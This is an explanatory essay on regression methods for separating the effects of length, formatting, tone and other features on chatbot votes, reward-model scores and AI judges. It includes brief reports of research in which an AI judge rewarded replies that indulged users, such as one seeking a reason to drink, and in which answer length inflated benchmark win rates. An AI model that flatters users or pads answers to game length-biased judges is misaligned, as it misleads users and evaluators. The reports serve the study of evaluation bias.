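When LMSYS added length to its regression on formatting, the coefficient on lists fell by almost three quarters. Adding formatting to the regression on length reduced the length coefficient by 7%. Most of the apparent appeal of lists to these voters was therefore associated with the length of the responses that contained them.

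The chatbot strengths also make the length coefficient depend mainly on comparisons in which a chatbot's answer was unusually long or short for that chatbot and its opponent. If one chatbot always wrote long answers and always won, the regression could attribute the wins to its strength and leave the length coefficient unchanged. The prompt constants play much the same role in a regression of scores.

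Controlling for style changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, fell from 6th place to 11th, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The change alone doesn't show that the new order is better.

Chen and colleagues added emojis and tone to the features. They had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the chatbots' responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The coefficients for tone were small, at 0.0285 for a very positive tone and −0.0428 for a negative one, compared with 0.2381 for length. When they removed length and formatting from the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.0419.

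Chen and colleagues also counted how often each tone beat each of the others, without controlling for anything. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure includes the effect of their other advantages, such as coming from stronger chatbots. Very negative responses beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who ask a chatbot to insult them. A single coefficient for each tone can't represent how a harsh reply suits only some requests.

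Scale AI found that its users favoured longer responses, richer formatting and, more surprisingly, responses that took longer to load. It suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of careful thought, or that its equation may leave out something that affects both the wait and the votes. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects when chatbots used web search, and it returned its web search ranking to the basic equation while it studied those effects.

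### Setting the length difference to zero

AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots, uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Each chatbot answers 805 prompts, and the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, compares every answer with one from a fixed opponent, also GPT-4 Turbo. A chatbot's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. Developers could raise this rate by asking for longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

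Their correction asks what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. It begins with a logistic regression of the judge's verdicts that has three terms:

P(chatbot wins) = σ(chatbot term + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + prompt term)

The function tanh flattens large differences. A difference in length of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, a difference of two as 0.96, and no difference can count for more than 1, so lengthening an already very long answer has almost no further effect. Each chatbot has its own length coefficient, φ. The prompt term accounts for the opponent being harder to beat on some prompts than on others. Dubois and colleagues estimate prompt difficulty once, from all the chatbots together, and then fit each chatbot separately, so adding a new chatbot to the ranking doesn't change the results of the others.

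After fitting the equation, they set the length difference to zero, predict the probability of a win on each prompt again, and average the predictions. For example, an invented chatbot might have a chatbot term of −0.8, a φ of 1 and an answer one standard deviation shorter than the opponent's, on a prompt whose term is zero. Its fitted probability of winning is σ(−0.8 − 0.76), or 17%. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.8), or 31%. The correction was just as large for one real chatbot, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote answers a little over half as long as the opponent's. The correction raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2%.

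LMSYS calls length a confounder. Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, because the choice of chatbot affects the length of the answers, which in turn influences the judge. Both remove the influence of length in nearly the same way, but the mediator description makes it clearer that the corrected figure is hypothetical, since the chatbots' real answers differ in length.

The prediction is least reliable when the chatbot's answers are rarely as long as the opponent's. To demonstrate this, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The judge gave the resulting set of answers a win rate of 3.7%. Almost all the losses were on very short answers, so the regression attributed them to length, and the corrected win rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute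 poor results to the chatbot first, reduced it to 12.2%. They report that the penalty had no noticeable effect on ordinary chatbots.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was asked for shorter or longer answers. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 chatbots that appeared in both. With so few chatbots, the improvement could be partly luck (p = 0.07 for the difference).

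### Why logistic coefficients change without confounding

In a linear regression, adding a variable that is unrelated to the existing features leaves their coefficients unchanged, apart from chance variation. But in a logistic regression, adding such a variable usually increases the coefficients in magnitude if the variable affects the verdict.

A small example shows why. A judge compares many pairs of responses, and in half of them response A contains a list while B never does. Separately, the two responses are equally accurate in half of the pairs, and B is more accurate in the other half. Lists and accuracy are unrelated, so a list in A is equally common in both halves. The table gives the share of pairs in which A wins:

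| | Neither has a list | Only A has a list | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate | 50% | 80% | 4 |
| B more accurate | 20% | 50% | 4 |
| All pairs together | 35% | 65% | 3.4 |

A list multiplies A's odds of winning by 4 whether or not B is more accurate. If the analyst ignores accuracy and pools the pairs, the odds ratio falls to 3.4, and the coefficient falls from 1.39 to 1.24. Both figures are correct, and the difference isn't due to confounding. The odds ratio is 4 among pairs with the same difference in accuracy and 3.4 across the whole mixture, because odds don't average the way probabilities do. The list raises the probability of a win by 30 percentage points in every row, including the last.

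The same thing happens with the invented reward model from earlier, whose score depends on length, lists and completeness with effects of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Lists and completeness are unrelated once length is held fixed, so a linear regression of the score differences gives lists a coefficient of 0.30 with or without completeness. Now suppose the analyst sees only which response in each pair scored higher, and all the variables are normally distributed. A logistic regression on length and lists gives lists a coefficient of about 0.5. Adding completeness raises it to about 0.6, although the effect of lists on the score has not changed.

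This happens because verdicts aren't measured in points, so logistic regression measures each effect relative to the variation that the equation leaves unexplained. Adding completeness explains part of that variation, so the coefficient for lists grows even though its effect hasn't changed. With all three features in the equation, the coefficients are about 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. They have the same proportions as the true effects, but their size depends on the amount of noise.

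A change in a logistic coefficient can therefore be ambiguous. If the coefficient of length rises after the analyst adds a measure of accuracy, confounding may have hidden part of the effect, or the new variable may simply have reduced the unexplained variation. A fall is easier to interpret, because adding a variable unrelated to length pushes the length coefficient away from zero. So the drop from 0.267 to 0.249 in LMSYS's length coefficient suggests that length and formatting overlap.

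Comparisons between graders have the same difficulty. If human voters choose more erratically than an AI judge, all their coefficients will be smaller, even if both give length and lists the same relative importance. An analyst can avoid this by comparing ratios, such as the coefficient of length divided by that of lists, provided both equations contain the same features in the same units. The analyst can also use the fitted equation to predict the probability of each verdict with and without the feature, then average the change. In the example with lists and accuracy, the average change is 30 percentage points whether or not accuracy is in the equation.

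## How much of the score each feature explains

Someone deciding what to fix in a reward model may want to know how much of the variation in scores comes from length, how much from lists, and so on. R² gives the percentage of variation that all the features explain together, and it doesn't depend on their units. But when features are correlated, dividing R² among them requires an extra rule, and the data don't determine which rule is best.

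### Why the order matters

In the invented reward model, length alone explains 39.7% of the variance in score and lists alone explain 32.5%. These figures add up to 72.2%, but a regression on both features explains only 45.5%. Lists therefore seem to add 5.8 percentage points to R² if the analyst adds them after length, while length seems to add 13.0 points if it is added after lists.

| | Entered first | Entered second |
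|---|---|---|
| Length | 39.7% | 13.0% |
| Lists | 32.5% | 5.8% |

Neither order is wrong. With both features in the equation, the predicted score is 0.45 × length + 0.30 × lists, and its variance has three parts:

0.45² + 0.30² + 2 × 0.45 × 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.2025 + 0.09 + 0.162 = 0.4545

The first part comes from differences in length and the second from differences in lists. The third part exists only because long responses also tend to contain lists (the correlation is 0.6), so there is no more reason to assign it to length than to lists. The feature entered first gets all of the third part, plus the share of the other feature's own part that it predicts. Length predicts 36% of the variance in lists, so lists entered second keep only 64% of 0.09, which gives the 5.8%. If the features were uncorrelated, the third part would be zero and the order wouldn't matter.

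Correlated features can also explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone. Suppose another reward model adds 0.5 points for each standard deviation of length and subtracts 0.3 for each standard deviation of lists. The two features again have a correlation of 0.6, and noise brings the variance of the score to 1. Responses with more lists lose points for the lists but on average gain the same number for being longer, so lists have no correlation with the score and explain 0% of it alone. An analyst who tested features one at a time would therefore discard lists, even though adding them to an equation that already contains length raises R² from 10.2% to 16.0%.

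### Averaging over the orders

A common compromise is to average each feature's contribution over all possible orders. The result is the feature's Shapley share, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the formula in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In the invented example there are two orders:

share of length = (0.3969 + 0.1296) / 2 = 0.263

share of lists = (0.3249 + 0.0576) / 2 = 0.191

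The shares of 26.3% and 19.1% add up to the full 45.5%, apart from rounding, and they don't depend on which feature the analyst entered first. With two features, the formula gives each one what it adds when entered second, plus half of the overlap. Splitting the overlap equally is a convention and isn't evidence about the reward model. Ten features can be entered in 3,628,800 orders, but a feature's contribution depends only on which features are already in the equation, so about a thousand regressions are enough.

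Shapley shares don't rank features by their effects. The invented reward model adds 0.2 for each standard deviation of length and 0.3 for lists, but length has the larger share. Adding a measure of completeness makes the equation exactly right, but length still has a larger share (17.9%) than lists (16.1%), and completeness has 30.2%. Even if length had no effect on the score, with extra noise making up the lost variance, it would have a share of 7.2%. Length is correlated with both lists and completeness, so it would still improve the prediction whenever it entered the equation before either of them.

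Making all responses equally long could reduce the variance in score by more or less than length's 26.3% share. If the analyst kept only responses of one length, the variance would fall by 39.7%, assuming that the variables are normally distributed, because these responses would also be more alike in lists and completeness. If editors instead made every response the same length without changing its lists or completeness, the variance would fall by 21.2%.

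The shares also depend on the choice of features. Suppose the analyst adds a character count that correlates almost perfectly with the token count. The equation predicts no better, but the two measures of length have a combined share of 30.8%, and the share of lists falls from 19.1% to 14.7%. A study with five measures of length and one of tone will therefore tend to find that length matters more.

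### SHAP values

SHAP values rely on the same averaging, but they divide up a single prediction instead of R². For each response, they show how far each feature moves the prediction away from the average prediction:

predicted score = average prediction + SHAP value of feature 1 + SHAP value of feature 2 + …

Suppose a response is two standard deviations longer than average and has an average number of lists. With coefficients of 0.45 for length and 0.30 for lists, the equation predicts a score 0.9 above average. In the simplest version of SHAP, each feature's value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, so length gets 0.9 and lists get 0. A conditional version, which accounts for which feature values usually occur together, gives 1.08 to length and −0.18 to lists, because a response this long would usually contain more lists. In both versions, the two values add up to 0.9.

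SHAP values describe what an equation predicts, whether or not the prediction is accurate. They don't depend on the actual score, so they would be the same if this response scored 2 points below average. To summarise many responses, analysts often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature. This average is in the units of the outcome, so it isn't a share of variance, and it can be large even when the equation has a low R².

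Verhoeven and colleagues used SHAP values to study what reward models memorise. They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on overlapping parts of a collection of human comparisons, so that 20 copies were trained on any given pair of responses and 5 were not. For each pair, they averaged the probability that the copies gave to the response the person had preferred, separately for the copies that were and weren't trained on the pair. They then trained a small neural network to predict these averages from 84 annotated features of the responses and information about the users and chatbots.

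The outcome in this regression is how well the reward model agrees with people on a pair, not the reward score. A large SHAP value for length therefore means that the difference in length helped the network predict whether the reward model would agree with the person, not that the reward model gave the longer response a high score. The reward models did better on unseen pairs when the person had preferred the longer and more complex response, and they had to memorise many of the pairs in which the person had preferred the simpler one. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models rely too much on length when scoring new responses.

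Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the work on a second collection of comparisons. For pairs that the reward models hadn't seen, the network had an R² of 0.52 on the first collection and 0.38 on the second. The SHAP values for the second collection therefore divide up predictions that leave 62% of the variance unexplained. They add that their results are associations and don't identify the causes inside the reward models.

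### An AI judge in three settings

Eshuijs and colleagues decomposed the scores that an AI judge gave as the reward in training. They used reinforcement learning to train 11 open language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote several replies to a prompt, the judge scored them, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. The regressions cover 15,636 replies to simulated users who wanted encouragement or agreement, such as one who, according to the judge's instructions, "would like to drink and is looking for a reason to justify it".

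The first regression in each setting contains only the rating of how far the reply indulged the user, and the second adds the nine text features:

| Setting | Replies | R², indulgence alone | R², with text features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from a general chatbot | 5,080 | 0.291 | 0.477 |
| Therapy with a life-coach chatbot | 5,528 | 0.054 | 0.241 |
| Politics | 5,028 | 0.652 | 0.698 |

The text features add about 19 percentage points in the advice and therapy settings and 5 in politics. Indulgence enters the regression first, so it is credited with all the variance it shares with the text features. This overlap could be large, since a reply that encourages someone to start smoking probably contains few warnings. Eshuijs and colleagues don't report how much the text features explain alone, which is needed to calculate Shapley shares for the two groups. In the advice setting, indulgence's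 Shapley share could be anywhere from 14.6%, if the text features alone explained the full 47.7%, to 29.1%, if there were no overlap. In the therapy setting, the text features explain more than indulgence in either order, unless the two groups together explain more than the sum of what each explains alone.

The gain from the text features may also be somewhat overstated, because Eshuijs and colleagues based their choice of features on badly predicted replies and then measured the gain on data from the same experiment. Features chosen to account for known misses are likely to do better on those replies than on new ones. Ordinary overfitting would add little, since nine random features would raise R² by only about 0.2 percentage points with 5,000 replies. The regression would have been a stronger test if they had settled on the features before collecting new replies to test them on.

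Hedging, measured by phrases from the caution list, went with lower scores in the advice, therapy and politics settings. Its coefficient had the largest magnitude of any text feature in advice and therapy, and in therapy it also exceeded indulgence's in magnitude. Refusals went with lower scores in all three settings, and in politics their coefficient was more negative than hedging's. Referrals to a professional went with lower scores in advice and therapy but slightly higher scores in politics.

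These results come from a judge that scored responses while playing a particular kind of user. In the advice and therapy settings, the researchers told the judge that the user hates responses that refuse to engage, so a negative coefficient for refusals partly reflects those instructions. They didn't mention hedging, but a judge playing someone who wants an excuse to drink would likely give lower scores to responses with warnings. The same judge might score hedging differently for a user who wanted a careful answer.

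In politics, contrastive phrases such as "however" and "critics argue" had the largest positive coefficient of any text feature. This went against the expectations of Eshuijs and colleagues, who had included the phrases because they thought partisan users would dislike hearing the other side. When they read the replies, they found that many first mentioned the opposing view and then explained why the user was right, so the phrases did not reliably indicate a balanced reply.

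Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the low R² for indulgence in the therapy setting may only reflect safer replies there. Their human raters' scores fit this explanation. On a five-point scale, the raters gave sampled therapy replies an average indulgence score of 2.1 and advice replies 3.3.

A narrower range of responses can lower R². In the invented reward model, length alone has a slope of 0.63 and explains 39.7% of the variance. If the responses varied only half as much in length, with the same slope and the same errors around the line, length would explain 14.1%.

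### Two groups of features in people's ratings

Chen and colleagues report results for adding two groups of features to the regression in both orders, which shows how much the groups overlap. Their data are human ratings from PRISM, a public collection in which 1,396 people rated responses from 21 chatbots on a scale from 1 to 100. Each person typically saw four responses to an opening prompt. The regressions compare responses to the same prompt and start with constants for the chatbot that wrote each response and for the response's position on the screen.

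PRISM participants had also rated how important seven qualities were to them, including factuality, safety and creativity. Chen and colleagues designed one text feature to represent each quality. For example, the number of caution phrases represents safety, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response represents helpfulness. They also measured five features the survey hadn't asked about: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise for the user, and refusal language.

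| Features in the equation | R² within prompts |
|---|---|
| Chatbot and position only | 0.195 |
| With the seven survey features | 0.226 |
| With the five other features | 0.231 |
| With both groups | 0.256 |

The seven survey features, which were meant to match people's stated priorities, add 3.1 percentage points if they enter before the five unprompted features and 2.5 if they enter after them. The unprompted features add 3.6 points if they enter first and 3.0 if they enter second. The two groups overlap by only 0.6 points, so their Shapley shares, 2.8% for the survey features and 3.3% for the unprompted ones, are close to the figures from either order. The unprompted features add 0.5 points more than the survey features when the two groups are compared at the same position.

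The overlap between the features and the chatbot constants matters more. Like the chatbot strengths in Arena's equation, the constants absorb any appeal of length that comes from some chatbots always writing longer answers. The 6.1 points from the two groups are therefore what the features explain beyond each chatbot's average appeal. Length and style may contribute more in total, but Chen and colleagues don't report a regression without the constants.

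In a test on ratings from later in the conversations, where people compared two responses from the same chatbot, the coefficients predicted the preferred response in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, against 50% for guessing. They helped predict new choices but left most of them unexplained.

Hedging made almost no difference to these human ratings, which were 0.05 points higher out of 100 for each additional standard deviation of caution phrases (standard error 0.16). This is compatible with the AI judge's lower scores for hedging, because the people in PRISM were rating answers for themselves and hadn't been selected for wanting encouragement. Refusal language was associated with human ratings that were 2.14 points lower.

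### Differences between prompts and within them

Chen and colleagues' R² covers only score differences between responses to the same prompt. A regression that pools all responses also has to account for differences between prompts. If every prompt has the same number of responses, the total variance is exactly the variance of the prompts' mean scores plus the average variance of the responses around those means.

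The two tax answers from the earlier example score 1.0 and 0.6, and the two poems score 3.0 and 2.4. The prompt means are 0.8 and 2.7. The variance between prompts is 0.9025, or 93% of the total, and the variance within prompts is 0.065. With a constant for each prompt, length explains 96% of the variance within prompts, or 6.5% of the total variance. Statistical software that counts the constants as features will report an R² of 99.7%, nearly all due to the constants. The 96%, 6.5% and 99.7% figures all come from the same regression, so a study that quotes one needs to say what it is a percentage of.

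For a reward model trained on comparisons, the division of variance into between-prompt and within-prompt parts is also somewhat arbitrary. Subtracting 1.9 from both poem scores changes no preference and leaves the Bradley–Terry training objective unchanged. But it makes the prompt means equal, so the variance between prompts disappears and length explains 96% of the total variance instead of 6.5%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove in *Poolwise* that shifting each prompt's scores by its own constant can move the between-prompt share to any value from 0 to just under 100%.

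They also measured how much of the variance in existing reward models' scores came from differences between prompts. On HelpSteer2, a dataset with two responses to each prompt, the share was 34% to 64% across six reward models. The estimate for human helpfulness ratings of the same responses was −1%, which is zero within sampling error. (The estimate can be negative because it subtracts chance variation.) On HelpSteer, an older dataset, the share was 45% to 65% across 18 reward models and AI judges, and 26% for human ratings.

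Replacing every prompt with the same fixed instruction left the six reward models' shares on HelpSteer2 between 44% and 59%. Much of the clustering must therefore come from the response texts, which resemble each other when they answer the same prompt. Removing the contribution of length lowered the shares by at most 5 percentage points, so length is not the main reason for the clustering.

Differences between prompts can still carry information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of the six reward models to select the top-scoring 30% of HelpSteer responses, as a developer might when filtering training data. People had rated the responses from 0 to 4, and the selected ones averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then adjusted each score by subtracting the reward model's average for other responses to the same prompt, which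 left the ranking within every prompt unchanged. Selecting by the adjusted scores lowered the average rating by between 0.07 and 0.33 points, because fewer of the selected responses came from prompts with generally good responses.

The choice between a pooled regression and one with prompt fixed effects therefore depends on how developers use the scores. Best-of-n sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, so only the variance within prompts matters. Filtering a large dataset depends on the variance both within and between prompts, and the same features may explain the two unequally. On HelpSteer2, five human ratings of each response, including helpfulness and verbosity, explained 31% to 42% of the variance in reward scores within prompts, but 6% to 33% of the variance between prompts.

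## Features that occur together

A Shapley share includes part of the overlap between correlated features, but a regression coefficient doesn't. When length and lists are both in the equation, the coefficient of lists depends only on the variation in lists that length doesn't predict. If long responses nearly always contain lists, there is little such variation and the coefficient can be very uncertain, a problem called collinearity.

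### What remains of a feature

In the invented example, lists have a correlation of 0.6 with length, so the best prediction of lists from length is 0.6 × length. Subtracting the prediction leaves a new variable, which shows how much more of a response is in list form than is usual for its length:

leftover lists = lists − 0.6 × length

The variance of leftover lists is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. Their covariance with the score (the average product of the two variables' distances from their means) is 0.57 − 0.6 × 0.63 = 0.192, where 0.57 and 0.63 are the slopes for lists alone and length alone. The slope of the score on leftover lists is therefore 0.192 / 0.64 = 0.30, the same as the coefficient of lists in the regression on both features. In any linear regression, the analyst can find a feature's coefficient by predicting that feature from all the others and regressing the score on the prediction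 errors. With prompt fixed effects, the prompt constants also help predict the feature, so only differences between responses to the same prompt remain.

The less remains, the less precise the coefficient. For a standardised feature,

variance of the coefficient ≈ (variance of the errors / number of responses) × 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the feature's own variance that the other features predict, not a measure of how well the equation predicts the score. The last factor, 1 / (1 − R²), is the variance inflation factor, or VIF. At a correlation of 0.6, the VIF is 1 / (1 − 0.36) = 1.56, so the standard error is 1.25 times what it would be without the overlap. At a correlation of 0.95, the VIF is 10.3 and the standard error is 3.2 times as large. An analyst would then need 10.3 times as many responses to offset the overlap.

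With more than two features, a table of pairwise correlations may not reveal collinearity. Suppose the counts of headers, list items and bold phrases are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the analyst adds their total as a fourth feature. The total has a correlation of only 0.58 with each count, but the three counts together predict it perfectly, so its VIF is infinite and the regression has no unique solution.

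### Opposite signs

Collinearity can also produce implausible coefficients. Suppose bold text and lists have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and of 0.50 and 0.45 with the score. A regression on both gives bold text a coefficient of 0.74 and lists one of −0.26, although responses with more lists score higher on average. Changing the correlations with the score by 0.02 each, to 0.48 and 0.47, changes the coefficients to 0.34 and 0.14, so the one for lists becomes positive.

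The two coefficients add up to 0.49 in both cases. The regression estimates fairly precisely how the score changes when bold and lists increase together, because they very often do. The standard error of the sum is about a third of that of either coefficient. How the sum is divided between them depends on the few responses that have much of one and little of the other.

More data makes the coefficients of correlated features more precise but not necessarily easier to interpret. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, predicted the temperature at which materials become superconducting from 81 features of their chemical composition. Two of the features were the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses, which are nearly the same quantity. Both correlated with the temperature in the same direction, but their coefficients had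 opposite signs. Increasing the sample from 810 to 16,200 shrank the standard errors, but the signs stayed opposite. The equation predicted new materials about as well as the ones used to fit it, with an R² of about 0.74 for both, so good predictions did not show that each coefficient was meaningful by itself.

The negative coefficient for lists may be correct for responses with the same amount of bold text. But someone who wants to know how the reward score changes when a chatbot formats its answers more heavily needs the sum of the coefficients for lists and bold text.

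### Formatting in the French arena

Zilinskas and colleagues ran into the same problem with human votes. Their data come from Compar:IA, a French government website where users write a prompt, see responses from two anonymous chatbots side by side, and can continue the conversation before voting. They kept 137,293 votes from French conversations, excluding ties. Because 11.2% of the conversations continued after the vote, they measured only the text that the user could see when voting.

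Their equation has a strength for each chatbot, as in Arena's ranking, plus the standardised difference between the two responses in each feature. The formatting analysis covers 137,113 votes and 116 chatbots. They fitted each formatting feature alone and then all five together, with the chatbot strengths in the equation both times. The figures show how much the odds of winning change with a lead of one standard deviation:

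| Feature | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% |

Every figure falls when the regression includes the other features. Headers and lists lose about 60%, and the 95% interval for code blocks now includes zero. In a logistic regression, such drops suggest that the features overlap, so the figures in the "alone" column count the same advantage several times. Multiplying them would imply that a response one standard deviation ahead on all five features has 2.07 times the odds of winning, while the joint equation gives 1.44 times.

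The "together" column doesn't isolate the effect of each feature either, because longer responses have more of all five. Zilinskas and colleagues next added length and measures of readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. Some responses lacked one of these measures, which reduced the sample to 127,092 votes. To separate the effect of the new features from the effect of losing votes, they refitted the formatting equation on the smaller sample, where the figure for bold was +20.4%. It fell to +11.0% when they added length and the language measures. The figure for lists fell to +1.7%, which was no longer statistically significant, and the figure for length was +8.3%.

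The readability measures in this larger equation resemble the two measures of atomic mass. The Coleman–Liau and Flesch–Kincaid formulas both estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs, yet a higher Coleman–Liau value was associated with 3.4% higher odds of winning and a higher Flesch–Kincaid value with 3.7% lower odds. These opposite results are not good evidence that voters like difficult text by one formula and dislike it by the other, and Zilinskas and colleagues decline to interpret either formula on its own.

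Much of the pattern also came from differences between the chatbots. When Zilinskas and colleagues removed the chatbot strengths from the larger equation, the figures were much higher:

| Feature | Without chatbot strengths | With chatbot strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +29.1% | +11.0% |
| Vocabulary variety (moving window) | +32.3% | +16.8% |
| Mean sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% |

Sentence length is the clearest example. Chatbots that write long sentences win more often, but a given chatbot wins hardly more often when its sentences are longer than usual. People probably prefer these chatbots for other reasons. Bold and vocabulary variety are still partly associated with votes within a single chatbot, but this doesn't prove that they affect votes, since a chatbot might use more bold on the prompts it answers well. Reward scores can have the same problem when the responses come from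 several language models, and including a separate constant for each language model in the regression corrects it, as it does for votes.

### Dropping or merging features

A common remedy for collinearity is to drop any feature whose VIF is above a cut-off. Sharma and colleagues mention 10 as a rule of thumb. In their study of reward models, Revel and colleagues used 5, which drops a feature when the others predict more than 80% of its variance. The labels missing from their results include two that rated the coherence and human-likeness of the chatbot's side of the whole conversation, while the results keep the matching labels for its last reply. Such a rule is reasonable for near-duplicates, because dropping one loses little information.

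Dropping a feature may reduce the standard errors, but unless the feature only duplicates another, it also changes what the remaining coefficients mean. In the regression for the invented reward model, dropping lists raises the coefficient of length from 0.45 to 0.63. Responses that are one standard deviation longer have, on average, 0.6 standard deviations more lists. At 0.30 points per standard deviation, those lists add 0.18 points, which the regression now attributes to length. Similarly, the coefficient of lists in LMSYS's regression of human votes was much larger when length was left out.

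The VIF doesn't show which feature to drop. With two features, each predicts the other equally well, so both have the same VIF. An analyst who drops bold will report that lists matter, and vice versa. A VIF cut-off also ignores the size of the dataset. With Revel and colleagues' 160,800 pairs, a feature with a VIF of 10 has about the same precision as an uncorrelated feature would have with 16,080 pairs, which may be enough. In that case, dropping the feature distorts the other coefficients to remove uncertainty that is already included in the standard error.

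Merging the features avoids the choice between them. In their study of an AI judge, Eshuijs and colleagues used a single yes/no feature for formatting, which is "yes" if the response contains a list, bold text or a heading. This feature counts one bold word the same as a page of headed lists, and its coefficient doesn't show which kind of formatting gets higher scores. If the judge gave higher scores for lists and lower scores for headings, the two effects could cancel, and formatting would seem not to matter. An analyst can avoid some of these problems by keeping the features separate in the equation and adding up their coefficients afterwards, as in the calculation of the 1.44 for the five French features.

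The analyst also has to decide what belongs in a group. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) groups by meaning, using a language model, GPT-5.4, to sort the phrases that AI judges cited about essays into features. These features are easy to name, but two features with different meanings can still be highly correlated, as length and lists are. Principal component analysis groups by correlation instead, replacing the features with uncorrelated weighted sums of them. However, a coefficient for a sum like "0.6 × length + 0.5 × lists − 0.3 × questions" is hard to act on.

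### Penalised regression

Ridge regression keeps all the features but discourages large coefficients. It minimises

average squared error + penalty × sum of squared coefficients

Large coefficients with opposite signs improve the fit very little when the features are nearly the same, so even a small penalty removes them. For bold and lists with a correlation of 0.95, and correlations of 0.50 and 0.45 with the score, the results are:

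| Penalty | Bold | Lists | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | −0.26 | 25.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | −0.17 | 25.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 24.5% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 20.7% |

Raising the ridge penalty from 0 to 0.1 lowers R² by about one percentage point and changes the sign of the coefficient of lists. Analysts usually choose the penalty that predicts new data best, but several penalties may predict almost equally well and give different coefficients. Sharma and colleagues found this in their physics data and conclude that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one penalty for interpretation. They also show that a version of the VIF adapted to ridge regression can't exceed 1 / (4 × penalty), so a penalty of 0.025 keeps it at or below 10. That makes the coefficients stable from sample to sample, but they can still be wrong.

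The ridge penalty stabilizes the coefficients of correlated features by pulling them towards each other. Suppose the reward model adds 0.5 points for each standard deviation of bold and nothing for lists. If the two features have a correlation of 0.95 and the penalty is 0.1, ridge regression gives coefficients of 0.32 for bold and 0.15 for lists, however many responses the analyst collects. With enough responses, ordinary least squares would approach the correct values of 0.5 and 0.

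Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, used ridge regression because their features were correlated. Eleven language models wrote 5,500 cover letters, and nine of those models also judged them. A separate regression for each judge related its scores to 19 features of the letters. Similarity to the job advertisement had an average coefficient of 0.83, compared with 0.30 for ease of reading. A gap that large is unlikely to depend on the ridge penalty, but some of the smaller results might.

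Seven of the 19 features are the probabilities that a classifier gave to seven emotional tones, including joy and neutral. Pagan and colleagues found that judges with a higher coefficient for joy had a lower one for neutral, which they call a genuine preference rather than a measurement artifact. But the seven probabilities add up to 1, so adding the same amount to all seven unstandardised coefficients and adjusting the constant leaves the predictions unchanged. Ordinary least squares therefore has no unique solution. Ridge regression gives the solution with the smallest coefficients, some positive and some negative. In these letters, when the probability of joy rose, that of neutral fell by almost the same amount, so the other tones varied little, and a positive coefficient for one of the two nearly forces a negative coefficient for the other. The opposite coefficients are therefore a single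 finding, which may well be that the judges prefer joyful letters to neutral ones.

Their result for reading ease has a similar difficulty. The judges' coefficients were positive for both easy reading and long words, but Pagan and colleagues note that essentially none of the eleven writers combined the two. The readability formula uses words per sentence and syllables per word, and the regression also includes word count, sentence count and average word length in letters. Once these are fixed, a text can score as easier to read mainly by using words with fewer syllables for their length, such as "strength" instead of "area", and the judges probably don't care about that.

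A penalty can also be too weak to have much effect. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits each AI judge's verdicts with a penalised logistic regression on up to 50,013 pairs, with C = 1. In common statistical software, C multiplies the total error over all pairs, so with 50,000 pairs the weight of the penalty relative to the average error is about 1/50,000. Using the same setting for every judge makes the judges comparable, but a penalty this weak would barely change the coefficients of two features with a correlation of 0.95.

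### Several equations and better data

No single equation determines how to divide the overlap, so an analyst can report several. Across all the equations described here for the French votes, the figure for bold ranged from +11.0% to +29.1% and the figure for lists from +1.7% to +16.8%. Bold was associated with winning in every one, but the figure for lists depended almost entirely on which other features were included. Zilinskas and colleagues also refitted their largest equation on the 91,070 votes in which the website had paired the chatbots at random. The figure for bold changed from +11.0% to +12.4% and the figure for vocabulary variety from +16.8% to +16.0%, but the figure for length fell from +8.3% to +5.0%, below the lower end of its original 95% interval.

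*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models choose between items such as names and numbers, reports both the simple preference for each feature and its logistic regression coefficient. The two sometimes disagree, in part because the regression can shift weight between correlated features, so reporting both is more informative than reporting only one.

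Reporting several equations means the reader doesn't get a single, simple answer. The range of estimates could have been wider or narrower if the analyst had chosen different equations, so it isn't a confidence interval. Agreement between the equations also doesn't prove much if they all leave out the same factor.

Of the remedies, only collecting responses in which the features vary separately adds information about each feature. An analyst could ask a language model to answer each prompt in four ways: short without lists, short with lists, long without lists and long with lists. If the model follows the instructions, length and lists are nearly uncorrelated and the VIF falls to about 1. If the features previously had a correlation of 0.95, a tenth as many responses would then give the same precision. Revel and colleagues similarly suggest labeling the data used to train reward models so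 that developers could balance incidental features across the values they want to teach.

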